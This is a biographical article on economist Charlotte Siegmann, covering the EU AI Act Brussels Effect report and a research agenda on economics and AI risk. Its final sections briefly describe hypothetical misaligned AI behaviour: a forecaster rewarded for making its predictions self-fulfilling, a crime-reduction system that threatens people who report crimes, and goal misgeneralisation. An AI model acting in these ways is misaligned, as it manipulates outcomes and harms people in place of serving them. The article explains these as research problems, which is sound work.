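# Charlotte Siegmann: career and work on AI governance and economics

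## Education, Oxford and the route into AI governance, to 2023

Charlotte Siegmann is an economics researcher who works on AI governance, the study and design of the rules, institutions and norms that shape how people build and use AI. Siegmann has two main works in the field. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written with Markus Anderljung, is a report of about ninety pages on whether European rules for AI will change what companies and governments do outside Europe. Siegmann held a junior research post at Oxford when it came out. *Economics and AI Risk* (2023), which Siegmann wrote alone, is a research agenda on what economists could contribute to the problems raised by very powerful AI. It lists Siegmann's affiliation as MIT.

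The European rules in question are mainly those of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it was still a draft when the report appeared. The EU has since adopted it. The Act sets duties according to the risk of a use. It prohibits a few practices, places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems, and requires the providers of some other systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

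"Brussels Effect" is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. In a de facto effect, companies follow EU rules in products they sell elsewhere, though no law there requires it, often because making one version of a product costs less than making two. In a de jure effect, other governments adopt rules modelled on the EU's. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which had both effects. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, a 2025 article on the AI Act, Bradford also found the pattern in competition policy, environmental standards, and health and safety rules. The article cites Siegmann and Anderljung's report among the works on whether the Act would follow the same path.

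The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Anderljung was head of policy, is a research organisation. In its annual report, GovAI (2023) said that its mission of shaping AI for the better dated back to 2016, and that governments and companies felt pressure to act on AI but had few concrete policy proposals to choose from. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), where Siegmann worked, was an Oxford research centre that used philosophy and economics to study how people can do the most good with limited resources.

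### The post at the Global Priorities Institute

Siegmann's documented career begins at Oxford. It is unclear where Siegmann studied before that, or for what degree, because GPI's staff page gave only a name and a job title, and the author notes on the publications mention nothing before the Oxford post.

The job title was predoctoral research fellow in economics. A predoctoral fellow is a paid researcher, usually with a first degree, who assists senior economists before starting a doctorate. The Global Priorities Institute's job description for one round of hiring, *Pre-doctoral Research Fellow in Economics*, listed a full-time contract of one or two years, at the fellow's choice, and a salary of roughly £29,000 to £35,000. Fellows were to split their time about equally between assisting a member of Oxford's economics faculty, pursuing independent research on the institute's agenda, and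 helping to plan the institute's research, for instance by reviewing the literature on a topic that might deserve a paper.

GPI was formally part of the Faculty of Philosophy, but it tried to match each fellow with an economist who had related interests. Fellows also got desk space in the Department of Economics, could attend its seminars and, with approval, could take an optional course from its graduate programme. This was preparation for a doctorate, and applicants had to be interested in doing economics research at that level. They also needed a first degree in economics or a closely related subject, although final-year students could apply.

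GPI asked applicants for their best piece of economics writing, which did not have to be about the institute's topics. Longlisted applicants then spent twenty minutes answering questions on video about their interest in global priorities research and in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Shortlisted candidates wrote a research proposal of up to 1,000 words, did a short work task and had an interview.

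GPI had started the programme because many young people with economics degrees were keen on these questions but hardly any senior economists worked on them, so students had few obvious people to learn from. The institute hoped to get such students into strong graduate schools and eventually to establish a field. It thought that theory would usually be more useful than data at this stage, since there is little direct evidence about effects over very long periods. The areas it named as promising included microeconomic theory, political economy and the economics of catastrophic risk.

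A later advert on EconJobMarket, *Pre-Doctoral Research Fellow in Economics*, offered much the same terms, with applications closing in January 2022 and an expected start that September. Siegmann was on the staff by June 2022, so probably joined through an earlier round. Both adverts are good evidence of what the programme involved, but they can't show which economist Siegmann assisted, or on what.

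The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025, according to its *History of GPI*. The history reports fourteen placements for alumni of the predoctoral programme, at universities including Berkeley, Stanford, Chicago and Oxford, with one at MIT and another at MIT's business school, Sloan. It does not name the alumni, so although Siegmann's later affiliation fits the list, assigning either MIT place to Siegmann would be a guess.

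### Dating the Oxford period

The earliest record of the work on the Brussels Effect predates that of the Oxford post. In their acknowledgements, Siegmann and Anderljung thank two outside audiences from September 2021, an all-hands meeting of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the book club of the European Governance Research Network. That was five months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act and eleven months before the report came out. The acknowledgements don't mention where Siegmann was working at the time.

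The earliest firm date for Siegmann's post at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is 23 June 2022, when the institute's archived *Our team* page listed three predoctoral fellows, including Siegmann, and two postdoctoral researchers in its economics research team. The report followed in August, and its author note gave the same job title. The two authors discussed their findings for half an hour on The Tech Brief, a podcast from the news outlet Euractiv, on 2 September, according to Metacast's podcast listing, *AI Act and the Brussels effect* (2022). Siegmann was introduced there as a predoctoral research fellow at Oxford.

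On 1 June 2023, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a short summary of the report, *The Brussels Effect and AI* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2023). Its author note still lists Siegmann at GPI and is the last evidence of the post. Author notes are often out of date, but this text was written or revised after the previous summer, since it mentions recent amendments to the AI Act on general-purpose systems. Siegmann signed the research agenda from MIT on 2 August 2023.

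None of these documents gives a starting date. GPI's contracts ran for two years at most, so if Siegmann had an ordinary contract and the June 2023 note was current, the post began no earlier than about June 2021. That would put the start between mid-2021 and mid-2022. The September 2021 presentations fall within that period, so Siegmann may have brought the project to Oxford or begun it there.

### The link with GovAI

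Siegmann clearly took part in GovAI's research to some degree. GovAI published the report, its head of policy was the co-author, and the acknowledgements include thanks to people who attended several of its work-in-progress sessions, where researchers present unfinished work for comment. These links don't establish that Siegmann was on GovAI's staff.

The available evidence suggests that Siegmann co-wrote the GovAI report from outside the organisation. The report's author note places Anderljung at GovAI and Siegmann at GPI, as do the podcast notes and the Montreal summary. GovAI does give titles to some people whose main job is elsewhere, and its team page lists affiliates and an adjunct fellow who work at places such as RAND and the Tony Blair Institute. If Siegmann had held such a title in 2022, the author note would have been the natural place to list it, but the note gives only the Oxford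 post. This isn't proof, because an earlier or very short fellowship could have gone unmentioned.

GPI's role in the report is less clear. Fellows had a third of their time for independent research on the institute's agenda, and a study of EU regulation could have counted. But the report is not on GPI's final list of publications from when it closed, which includes other work on AI by its staff. Siegmann may have worked on the report partly or wholly outside her fellowship.

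### Why study EU regulation

When the report came out, the two authors said that one of their main motives was to find out how valuable it is for someone concerned about the risks from advanced AI to work on EU AI policy. This is close to GPI's standing question of where a given amount of effort does the most good. People in AI governance were deciding at the time whether to devote a career or a grant to EU policy.

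Others had already made a case for doing so. Stefan Torges, whom the report singles out for special thanks, had written on how Europe might matter for AI governance. The two authors took up an argument with four premises, which in paraphrase run roughly as follows:

1. The EU will introduce regulation that affects how companies develop and deploy advanced AI.
2. People who put in enough effort can make that regulation better.
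3. The regulation will have effects outside the EU as well.
4. Work on EU regulation compares well with the other things the same people could be doing.

The conclusion is that people who want to shape AI's impact on the world should try to improve the EU's rules.

The authors thought the first premise likely because the EU seemed set to regulate more strictly than others. They admitted that it was difficult to tell how the rules would affect advanced systems, but a law requiring transparency, for example, could push companies to work harder on it and so shift research priorities around the world. They also thought the second premise likely, because although it is hard to know what good AI regulation looks like, they expected a draft of this kind to have room for improvement.

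They were unsure only about the third premise, and it prompted the report. It matters a great deal because many of the largest AI companies are American, and the EU can set conditions on what they sell in Europe. If those companies make a separate European version or leave the European market, people everywhere else will keep using systems the Act doesn't affect, and years of careful work on its text will protect only one region. If the companies sell the compliant version worldwide, or other governments copy the law, that work will protect many more people.

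Even if the third premise were clearly true, the argument would still depend on the fourth, which is a comparison. The authors considered the fourth likely too, but called it the trickiest after the third. If outsiders can improve EU regulation only at the margins, the gain is small wherever the rules end up applying, and the same people might do more good elsewhere. A study of how rules spread can show how far an improvement would spread, but it reveals little about how large an improvement anyone could achieve.

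This was a shared motive for one project. It doesn't show how Siegmann became interested in AI, or whether that interest came before the decision to train as an economist.

The authors also had a reason unrelated to anyone's choice of career. Many EU policymakers were enthusiastic about the AI Act because they expected it to spread, and governments elsewhere were trying to decide how closely to follow it. A government that expects its companies to comply with EU rules anyway has good reason to avoid incompatible rules, which would subject those companies to conflicting requirements. It could still set weaker requirements than the EU's without creating that conflict.

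## The Brussels Effect report with Markus Anderljung, 2022

According to their author note, Siegmann and Anderljung contributed equally to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* and randomised the order of their names, so no part of it can be credited to either one alone. They also presented it together, on Euractiv's podcast that September and in the 2023 summary. The summary repeats the findings almost unchanged, but it also includes a new question about whether, if EU rules spread because companies choose to apply them everywhere, the voluntary rules that AI companies set for themselves might spread as well.

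The AI Act was still a draft, so Siegmann and Anderljung could not measure its effects. They used economic reasoning to work out when a company would apply EU rules worldwide and when a government would copy them. They also compared AI with three older areas of EU law (data protection, product liability and product safety) and applied their findings to the Commission's draft of April 2021. They expressed most of their conclusions in words like "likely" or "plausibly", without giving numbers.

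### One product or two

A company that sells in Europe and elsewhere first has to decide whether the European market is still worth serving. If it stays, it can either sell the EU-compliant product everywhere or differentiate, selling one version in the EU and another outside. A de facto Brussels Effect occurs only if the company stays and doesn't differentiate.

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote the second decision as a comparison of profits outside the EU. Leaving out some smaller costs, selling one product worldwide pays better when

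(revenue from the compliant product − running costs of EU compliance)

is greater than

(revenue from the non-compliant product − cost of meeting other countries' rules − cost of keeping up two products).

The one-off cost of meeting the EU's rules appears on neither side, because the company has already paid it to stay in Europe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm makes hiring software and expects €80 million in revenue from customers outside the EU. Selling them the EU-compliant version would lose the firm €2 million of that revenue because the software is a little slower, and the extra monitoring staff would cost €1.5 million. A separate version would cost €0.5 million to adapt to other countries' rules and €4 million to train and maintain.

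| Case (invented figures, € million) | One compliant product | Two versions | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 78 − 1.5 = 76.5 | 80 − 0.5 − 4 = 75.5 | One product |
| Second version costs only 0.5 to keep up | 76.5 | 80 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 79 | Two versions |
| The same, but foreign buyers value compliance and revenue rises to 81 | 81 − 1.5 = 79.5 | 79 | One product |
| As first described, with ten times the sales outside the EU | 780 − 15 = 765 | 800 − 0.5 − 4 = 795.5 | Two versions |

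The last row is perhaps the least obvious. Lost sales and monitoring costs grow with the number of customers, while making a second version costs about the same however many people buy it. So a company with most of its customers outside Europe has more reason to differentiate.

### The five conditions

The authors built on Bradford's account and named five conditions that make a de facto effect more likely.

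**Market properties.** For EU rules to spread abroad, the EU has to be a large market for the product, and the sellers have to be multinational. EU chemical rules spread because the chemical industry is global, but EU metal rules did not, because hardly any metal firms sold across regions. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, based on figures for AI spending, software sales and GDP. (Their conclusion gives a range of 5 to 20%, which is inconsistent with that minimum and may be an error.) Large multinationals dominate AI as a whole, but many of the uses the Act treats as high-risk are in government services, where buyers prefer local suppliers.

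**Regulatory stringency.** EU rules must be stricter than other countries' on at least one point, or companies would have no stricter standard to apply abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the US to be laxer. They cited the political scientist David Vogel's finding that the EU began regulating risks more strictly than the US around 1990, and 2020 guidance in which the White House told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach to AI. They thought China might be stricter than the EU towards private companies, but many global firms already make separate products for the Chinese market.

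**Regulatory capacity** covers expertise, consistent rules across member states and the power to punish. The draft Act allowed fines of up to 6% of a company's global turnover, but the Commission expected each member state to hire only 1 to 25 extra people to enforce it. The drafting also raised doubts about expertise, since one article required training data to be complete and free of errors, which is close to impossible. A regulator that moves first also has an advantage, because others are then less likely to pass incompatible rules.

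**Inelastic demand.** Demand must not fall much if compliance makes products more expensive or worse. The Commission estimated that the Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it commissioned estimated up to 17%. Consumers in Europe can't easily avoid this by buying imports, because the rules cover those too. Buyers elsewhere can choose a non-compliant rival, though they may prefer a compliant product if they see compliance as a sign of quality, as buyers in Australia and New Zealand do with the EU's CE safety mark.

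The cost of differentiation depends most on how early in development a product's European and non-European versions have to split, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking. If a rule affects the training data, the company may have to train a second model. If it only requires a notice that the user is talking to a chatbot, the company can show the notice only to Europeans. Tesla did something similar when it restricted Autopilot in Europe through a software update to meet European rules and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

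These conditions explain why a company might decide either way, but Siegmann and Anderljung don't assign them weights. When the conditions conflict, as they do for most uses of AI, the forecast depends on the authors' judgement.

### What they expected companies to do

The Act's main requirements apply to a fairly small part of the market. The 2022 report and the 2023 summary both put the high-risk share of AI in the EU at an estimated 5–15%, a figure from the Commission's impact assessment.

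Within that share, Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident about products that already fall under EU safety law, especially medical devices. Makers of medical devices tend to sell one product worldwide, designed to satisfy both EU and US rules, and spend much of their development budget on studies of safety and effectiveness. A second version that required repeating those studies would be very expensive.

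In their detailed discussion, Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure about software that hires, fires or assigns tasks to workers, although their summary lists some of these systems among the cases where an effect is particularly likely. Bad publicity could push companies towards the stricter standard everywhere, but the signs of a good employee may differ between regions, which is a reason to train separate models anyway. They also saw some chance of an effect for systems that identify or categorise people by their bodies, and for legal software. The Act wouldn't cover software that private law firms use, so the effect there would depend on customers wanting the strictest standard available.

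Siegmann and Anderljung expected little Brussels effect for credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing, border control and most other government uses of AI. These markets are regional, so EU rules would spread abroad only with some additional factor, such as a few global suppliers selling to many governments.

The individual requirements also differ in how likely they are to spread. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that those on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and documentation were reasonably likely to, since a company that has improved a model or written its documentation for Europe can reuse the work cheaply. Risk management looked similar, because a quality management system might cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year after that. Rules on training data might or might not spread. They force changes early in development, which favours selling one product everywhere,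 but if regulators read them as a demand for European data, companies would have to build separate models.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected the Act's bans to have almost no de facto effect outside Europe, since a company can withdraw a banned product from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere. The possible exception was the ban on harmful "subliminal techniques". If it covered the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, the platforms might have to redesign them from the ground up.

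Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, that other companies adapt for their own products. The Commission's draft had no rules for them, but in May 2022 the French presidency of the EU Council proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that others might put to high-risk uses. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a Brussels Effect was plausible for some large providers if something like this became law. Even without it, a customer building a high-risk product might insist on a compliant model. A provider could also avoid the need to comply by forbidding high-risk uses, and OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3 already ruled out helping to decide who gets credit, a job or housing.

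### Governments that copy the law

A de jure effect can come about in four ways, which Siegmann and Anderljung call channels:

- **Blueprint adoption.** A government copies the EU's rules because it expects them to meet its own goals.
- **Multilateralism.** The EU promotes its approach through negotiations and international standards bodies.
- **The de facto channel.** Companies that already follow EU rules everywhere lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on domestic competitors.
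- **Conditionality.** The EU rewards similar laws, for instance with easier trade. Japan strengthened its privacy rules and then received an EU decision that made data transfers easier.

Siegmann and Anderljung considered the first two the most likely for AI. They found only one clear case of the third leading to an EU-style rule elsewhere, an environmental management standard from the 1990s, though the heads of Apple, Microsoft and Google's parent company did call for an American privacy law after the GDPR. They thought conditionality unlikely, because the Act doesn't reach as far beyond the EU's borders as the GDPR does.

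Siegmann and Anderljung thought that China was more likely than the US to copy parts of the EU's AI Act. China had drawn on EU law for competition policy, chemicals and data protection, while the US federal government had rarely done so. But they didn't expect the Chinese government to accept limits on its own surveillance, and by 2022 China had already passed rules for recommendation algorithms, which left less for it to borrow. In the US, they thought a state such as California would most likely adopt similar rules first, and companies subject to them would then want the same rules to apply nationally.

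Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a foreign law similar to an EU law isn't proof of a Brussels Effect, because two governments may be reacting to the same problem. They would call the spread of chatbot disclosure rules a "California Effect", since California passed such a law in 2018.

The case studies also show that a law can be widely copied and still have little effect. More than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, but it had led to few court cases even in Europe, and Siegmann and Anderljung found no evidence on whether it changed what companies did abroad. Data protection is a more encouraging precedent. In one study they cite, 58% of popular websites gave American users the GDPR's rights to delete their data and to take it elsewhere.

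### Whether the effect would be a good thing

When the report came out, Siegmann and Anderljung were about 75% confident that a stronger Brussels Effect is desirable. One reason was that it could counter a race to the bottom, in which countries weaken their rules to attract AI companies. They were more confident that improving the rules themselves was a good idea, and expected that work to be more valuable. These priorities are sensible, since good rules help Europeans even if they never spread, and spreading bad rules could do harm.

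*The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) gives a reason to doubt the 75%. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it wrote the Act as a product safety law under its power to regulate the single market. Product safety law treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a faulty machine, but it can miss harms to rights that are hard to quantify or that build up from many small acts. This approach also leaves companies and private standards bodies to turn vague legal aims into technical requirements. If the Act becomes the world's template, companies and governments may wrongly assume that compliance is enough to protect people's rights.

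The argument also weakens the case for focusing on improving the rules themselves. Better drafting can fix an impossible demand for error-free data, but it can't give the EU powers that its treaties withhold. Other governments don't have this constraint and could add stronger protections, so Almada and Radu thought the danger was greater when companies spread the standard than when governments do. They still worried that countries short of technical expertise would copy the Act unchanged.

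### Alex Engler's case for a smaller effect

Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, had published his own analysis two months before the report. His summary of it, *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, starts from a similar account of incentives but expects a smaller effect outside Europe. He accepted that manufacturers would rather not run separate production lines for Europe, and that a platform such as LinkedIn would struggle to isolate its European users from its job-matching algorithms. But he argued that much high-risk software is local, and that code is much easier to vary than a production line.

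Engler and Anderljung debated the question on 9 November 2022 at an online event run by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (*Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"*). Engler's best example was hiring software. Companies that make it often build a new model for each job advertisement from the client's own data, so they already make many versions and can apply EU rules only where they must. He granted that they might keep records the same way everywhere, but doubted that they would pay for human oversight where no law required it.

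Anderljung had made a similar point earlier in the debate, when he said that the rules' effect on Uber, for example, would depend on whether it used one algorithm across its markets or several. He had also wondered aloud whether he and Engler disagreed only about how to summarise their views.

Engler was largely right. Siegmann and Anderljung count any spread of EU regulation as a Brussels Effect, including partial spread and spread through negotiation, while Engler reserves the term for rules that the EU sets alone. American makers of medical devices sell heavily in Europe and help shape its standards, so he expected them to adapt to the new rules but also to soften them. He said that whether this still counts as a Brussels Effect is a matter of definition. He was more optimistic than Siegmann and Anderljung about disclosure rules for chatbots, which he expected to affect websites and apps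 around the world. They thought companies could easily confine the notices to Europe.

Anderljung thought the Council's latest proposal on foundation models was moving in the right direction, while Engler called it "deeply confused" because it regulated the models without clearly defining them or explaining what harm it would prevent. Both told the EU not to rush the law just to be first.

In *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, Ben Crum of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam describes Siegmann and Anderljung as particularly confident of the Act's worldwide impact, and Engler as more nuanced. His description of Siegmann and Anderljung fits their report's main conclusion better than its details, since they expected no strong de facto effect for most uses on the Act's high-risk list.

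### How the forecasts have held up

The forecasts about what governments would do have mostly held. The EU passed the first comprehensive AI law of any large jurisdiction in spring 2024. The US has stayed less strict at the federal level. Mok recounts in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025 and in July published a strategy built on removing regulatory barriers. The US still had no binding federal AI law at that point.

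The condition attached to the foundation model forecast has also been met, though in a different form from the French proposal. In the final text, as Almada and Radu describe it, providers of all general-purpose models must disclose information, and providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate that risk and answer to outsiders. A model falls into this second group if the Commission designates it or if it passes a set threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training. Almada and Radu see this as one of the likelier areas for a Brussels Effect, because the duties apply to the model itself and keeping a second large model for the rest of the world would be costly. It is less clear that the duties force a company to change the model, since a provider can disclose information to European regulators and customers without disclosing it to anyone else.

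The final text is weaker than the draft on high-risk systems, which affects the report's forecast. A provider can avoid the requirements by declaring, within guidelines and without outside approval, that its system poses no high risk. The more companies do this, the less compliance there is to spread beyond the EU. By August 2025, according to *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, pressure from Washington and from European companies had led the Commission to consider pausing the Act's implementation. A pause would also delay any test of the report's predictions for medical devices or hiring software.

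The central claim, that companies will sell EU-compliant AI outside Europe even where no law requires it, is still untested. Crum wrote that it was too early to judge the Act's influence from evidence, so he relied, as Siegmann and Anderljung had, on the nature of the technology and the text of the law. Siegmann and Anderljung had assumed that large multinationals would continue to dominate. Crum doubts that a few giants will control AI as they do most of the internet economy, and Mok adds that many countries now want their own models, trained on their own languages and cultures. Both points bear on the first of the five conditions, because a market split among national suppliers has fewer multinationals that could apply EU rules abroad.

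There is little evidence on whether other governments are copying the Act, and it is somewhat discouraging. In February 2025 China and all the EU member states backed a joint statement at the Paris AI summit that echoed many of the concerns in the Act but didn't cite it as a source. The US and the UK refused to sign. China's plan for global AI governance, published that July, relies on the United Nations and one of its agencies to set standards. The forecast that China would copy more from EU law than the US would was about domestic law, so the plan doesn't refute it, but the plan does show China promoting a way to set global rules that doesn't depend on the EU.

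The EU has at least used the multilateral channel. In November 2022 its governments authorised the Commission to negotiate a treaty on AI at the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, and to keep the treaty consistent with the Act. Almada and Radu don't count such direct pressure as a Brussels Effect, but under the report's broader definition it would be one if the treaty led other countries to adopt rules like the EU's.

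## MIT and the research agenda on economics and AI risk, from 2023

Siegmann moved from Oxford to MIT in the summer of 2023. The research agenda Siegmann signed that August lists an MIT affiliation but no position.

The only evidence of a doctorate at MIT is Siegmann's own profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the name Charlotte. It is headed "PhD @ MIT" and describes Siegmann as an incoming doctoral student and a summer fellow at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Siegmann's mentor was Evan Hubinger, who studies how AI systems might deceive the people training them. The profile is undated, but it describes the Oxford post as finished, so the summer was almost certainly that of 2023 and the doctorate probably began that autumn. The profile doesn't give the field, which is most likely economics. It is unclear whether Siegmann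 is still at MIT, or what Siegmann has published since 2023.

Before Oxford, according to the profile, Siegmann studied philosophy, politics and economics at the University of Warwick. Siegmann interned at the European Parliament and at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, though the profile doesn't say whether this was during or after the degree. The work there was on the consultation over the European Commission's AI White Paper, which set out options for regulating AI in 2020, before there was a draft of the AI Act. Siegmann also worked as a grants consultant at Longview, which advises donors.

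### What the agenda is for

Siegmann's agenda describes research that economists could do on transformative AI, which Siegmann defines as AI with the abilities of human experts that could automate most of the tasks in the 2020 economy. Half of the agenda covers governance, and the other half covers controllability, Siegmann's word for making general-purpose AI systems reliably do what people want. Siegmann marked the agenda "Version 0.1" and "Preliminary". Some topics get several pages, while others get a single question and a link.

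Much of the agenda is a guide to other people's papers. Siegmann argues for her own views in only a few places, mainly on dual-use technology and on whether the economics of contracts can explain AI alignment.

In a background paper published the same day, Siegmann argued for doing this research early. The argument assumes that transformative AI could plausibly arrive this century, perhaps this decade, and that progress might then be too fast for society to prepare as it goes. To support the first assumption, Siegmann cited a 2022 survey of 738 AI researchers, whose average estimate was a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030 and 48% by 2050. Siegmann was cautious about these estimates because respondents may differ from those who didn't answer, the advances of the following year might have changed their minds, and it isn't clear that AI researchers are the right experts on forecasting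 AI.

The background paper groups the risks under controllability, concentrated power, misuse and the labour market. Siegmann makes a standard argument from industrial economics that the market may end up with a few firms that control access, because building an AI system is expensive, serving one more customer is cheap, and data from customers improves the system. Siegmann also suggests that Keynes, who predicted mass unemployment from technology, should perhaps have predicted inequality instead.

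Siegmann also thinks technologies and policies should be chosen together. The background paper expresses the ideal as maxₜ,ₚ wellbeing(t, p), which means choosing the combination of technology *t* and policy *p* that makes people as well off as possible. For example, in a country that shares out the profits, AI that replaces most workers might be better than AI that mainly assists them, but it might be much worse in a country that doesn't. Someone who ranked the two technologies under today's tax system could pick the wrong one.

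### Dual-use technology and the limits of exclusion

Governments have often dealt with dual-use technology, which can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, by barring bad actors from it. Siegmann argues that AI differs from nuclear, biological and chemical technology in ways that make this much harder:

- **Number of actors.** Many more organisations develop AI, and most of them are companies competing for profit.
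- **Ease of copying.** Someone can copy a model without the owner noticing.
- **Vagueness of the threat.** With uranium enrichment, most people worry about authoritarian or reckless governments. With AI, the danger could come from terrorists, foreign states, careless users or scientists, or a country's own government if it uses AI for surveillance.

To keep a technology from bad actors, a government first has to know who they are. A rule aimed at hostile states won't stop a careless laboratory at home, and a government is unlikely to deny itself access. The government then has to supervise everyone who holds the technology, including companies that earn more by giving more people access. A single failure may also be permanent, because whoever steals a model can pass on copies and nobody can recall them all.

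The argument is strong for a finished model. The contrast in how easily things can be copied is weaker with biology than with uranium, since genetic sequences are also information, although making a pathogen from one still takes a laboratory. The contrast is weaker still for the hardware used to train large models. As Siegmann notes elsewhere in the agenda, the largest training runs need specialised chips, whose production is fairly centralised, and chips can't be copied like files. Siegmann summarises a proposal by Yonadav Shavit for countries to monitor the hardware used in large training runs through software on the chips, records of each run and checks on the supply chain. Another paper Siegmann cites is about pricing computing power so that developers pay for the harm they might cause to others.

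Controls on hardware can also have loopholes. In 2022 the US began to require a special licence to export some Nvidia chips to China, and Nvidia soon found ways around the restriction. Even a perfect control on training would do little to stop someone from running a model they had already copied, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

Siegmann calls the economic side of this a possible "market failure", and the background paper gives the likely mechanism, which is that a company selling access to a model may not bear the resulting harm when a customer misuses it. Economists would usually propose liability or a tax. But Siegmann points out that liability works better when harm is visible and reversible, and a court cannot undo the harm from an engineered virus. Siegmann left open whether AI needs its own theory. The agenda notes that people are also dual-use,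 and that this doesn't mean something is wrong with the labour market.

### Companies, oversight and the gains from AI

Siegmann mostly reports earlier work by others on steering the technology itself. Charles Jones had asked whether society should develop human-level AI now, never, or later, when it can afford to switch the AI off. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman had modelled how far to slow the adoption of a technology while people are still learning how dangerous it is. Siegmann adds the practical questions of when a temporary ban makes sense, when developers should publish their models openly, and how to enforce rules on states that don't believe in the danger. Open publication could increase misuse while reducing inequality, which is one of the trade-offs that attracted Siegmann to the field.

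OpenAI's charter committed the company to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first, and to start helping it. Siegmann asks whether such a promise is beneficial and how anyone would enforce it. Another question in the agenda is what AI companies should tell each other. By June 2023, most leading companies seemed to have stopped sharing what they learned about making models more capable, partly to avoid a race, but sharing safety findings could still be useful.

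It is hard to know how much such secrecy achieves. In an undated forum comment on the spread of models like OpenAI's GPT-3, Charlotte wrote that how long rivals took to build their own versions was less interesting than how much GPT-3's release had sped them up. The speed-up is more useful to consider when deciding whether to publish, because rivals might have built the same thing anyway.

The agenda compares how AI companies were structured in 2023. OpenAI answered to a non-profit board, Anthropic was a public-benefit corporation, and Google DeepMind was part of a listed company. For a better structure, Siegmann refers readers to a 2023 post on her website about a "truly public multinational firm", but the agenda doesn't describe the proposal.

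Siegmann is more definite about democratic oversight. In the background paper, Siegmann says the comparison with nuclear technology may support democratic control of AI governance, without implying that everyone should be able to build or use AI. Questions in the agenda include whether an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, should have a monopoly on AI safety work, and what a company should do if it finds it has a system far better than human experts at strategy, coding and manipulation. The company could release the system or hand it to a state or the United Nations, and Siegmann doesn't choose between these options.

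The section on sharing the gains is again mostly a survey. Its main example is the Windfall Clause, a proposal published by GovAI under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away a large part of any exceptionally large profits. A company gives up little by promising early, since it may never make such profits. Siegmann also lists dividends for every citizen, national investment funds like Alaska's, and common ownership of computing power. Common ownership bears on one of the agenda's harder questions, which is how to reallocate ownership if workers can't retrain.

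### Forecasts that change the future

Siegmann hoped that forecasts could do for AI policy what economic models had done for climate policy. The precedent is DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus that links economic growth, emissions and warming. Such models let economists estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and governments can use it to judge whether a policy is worth its cost. Siegmann admits that the analogy is imperfect. AI may develop faster than the climate changes, and scientists will probably disagree about it for longer. It is also harder to quantify and has no obvious equivalent of the tonne of carbon dioxide.

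Economists could help to estimate the speed of "takeoff", or how quickly AI would go from human-level skills to far beyond them. If AI systems become as good as engineers at AI research, they could speed up the development of their successors. Tom Davidson had modelled this with semi-endogenous growth theory, in which growth comes from research but new ideas get harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower growth.

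In models of this kind, research output rises with the number of researchers raised to a power, λ. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as much, because some duplicate each other's work. If λ is above 1, researchers make each other more productive. In a forum exchange about human population growth, Charlotte argued that duplication might outweigh the benefit of exchanging ideas with more people, but conceded that λ could plausibly be above 1. The same parameter matters for takeoff, where the additional researchers would be copies of an AI system.

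Forecasts can also alter what they predict. In Siegmann's example, predicting that a girl called Katy will get top grades, or that she will be unemployed, may itself change her chances. This happens in policing when a model predicts more crime in poor districts. The police send more officers there and arrest more of the poor people who use cannabis, while wealthy users elsewhere go unnoticed. The arrests then seem to confirm the prediction.

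The problem also arises in the agenda's controllability half, where the forecaster is a very capable AI system. Developers could train one with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its true belief. A common version penalises the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An honest forecast for an event with a 50% chance has an expected penalty of 0.25. If announcing 95% would itself make the event 95% likely, the expected penalty would fall to 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Training would reward the system for making the world more predictable, whether or not that benefits anyone.

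Scoring rules also fail when people act on the forecast. If a government asks what would happen under each of two policies and adopts the one with the better forecast, nobody finds out whether the other forecast was right. Prediction markets that inform decisions have the same weakness, since bets on the rejected policy can't be settled. Siegmann took the idea of using AI as a forecaster from a 2023 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which fits with the fellowship that summer. The idea is probably the agenda's best argument for involving economists, who have studied scoring rules and markets for decades.

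### Valuing a training process

The controllability half begins with two ways training can go wrong. In goal misspecification, developers reward something other than what they want. Siegmann imagines an advanced system trained to reduce the number of reported crimes, which threatens people who report them because this is easier than preventing crimes. In goal misgeneralisation, the system does well in training but competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

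It is not entirely clear how worried Siegmann was about this. According to a footnote in the governance half, the fear of systems maximising a flawed measure had "lost a lot of teeth" with language models trained on human feedback. Siegmann thought it still applied to reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes. Developers have since come to use that method heavily for coding and reasoning, so the exception matters more now than in 2023.

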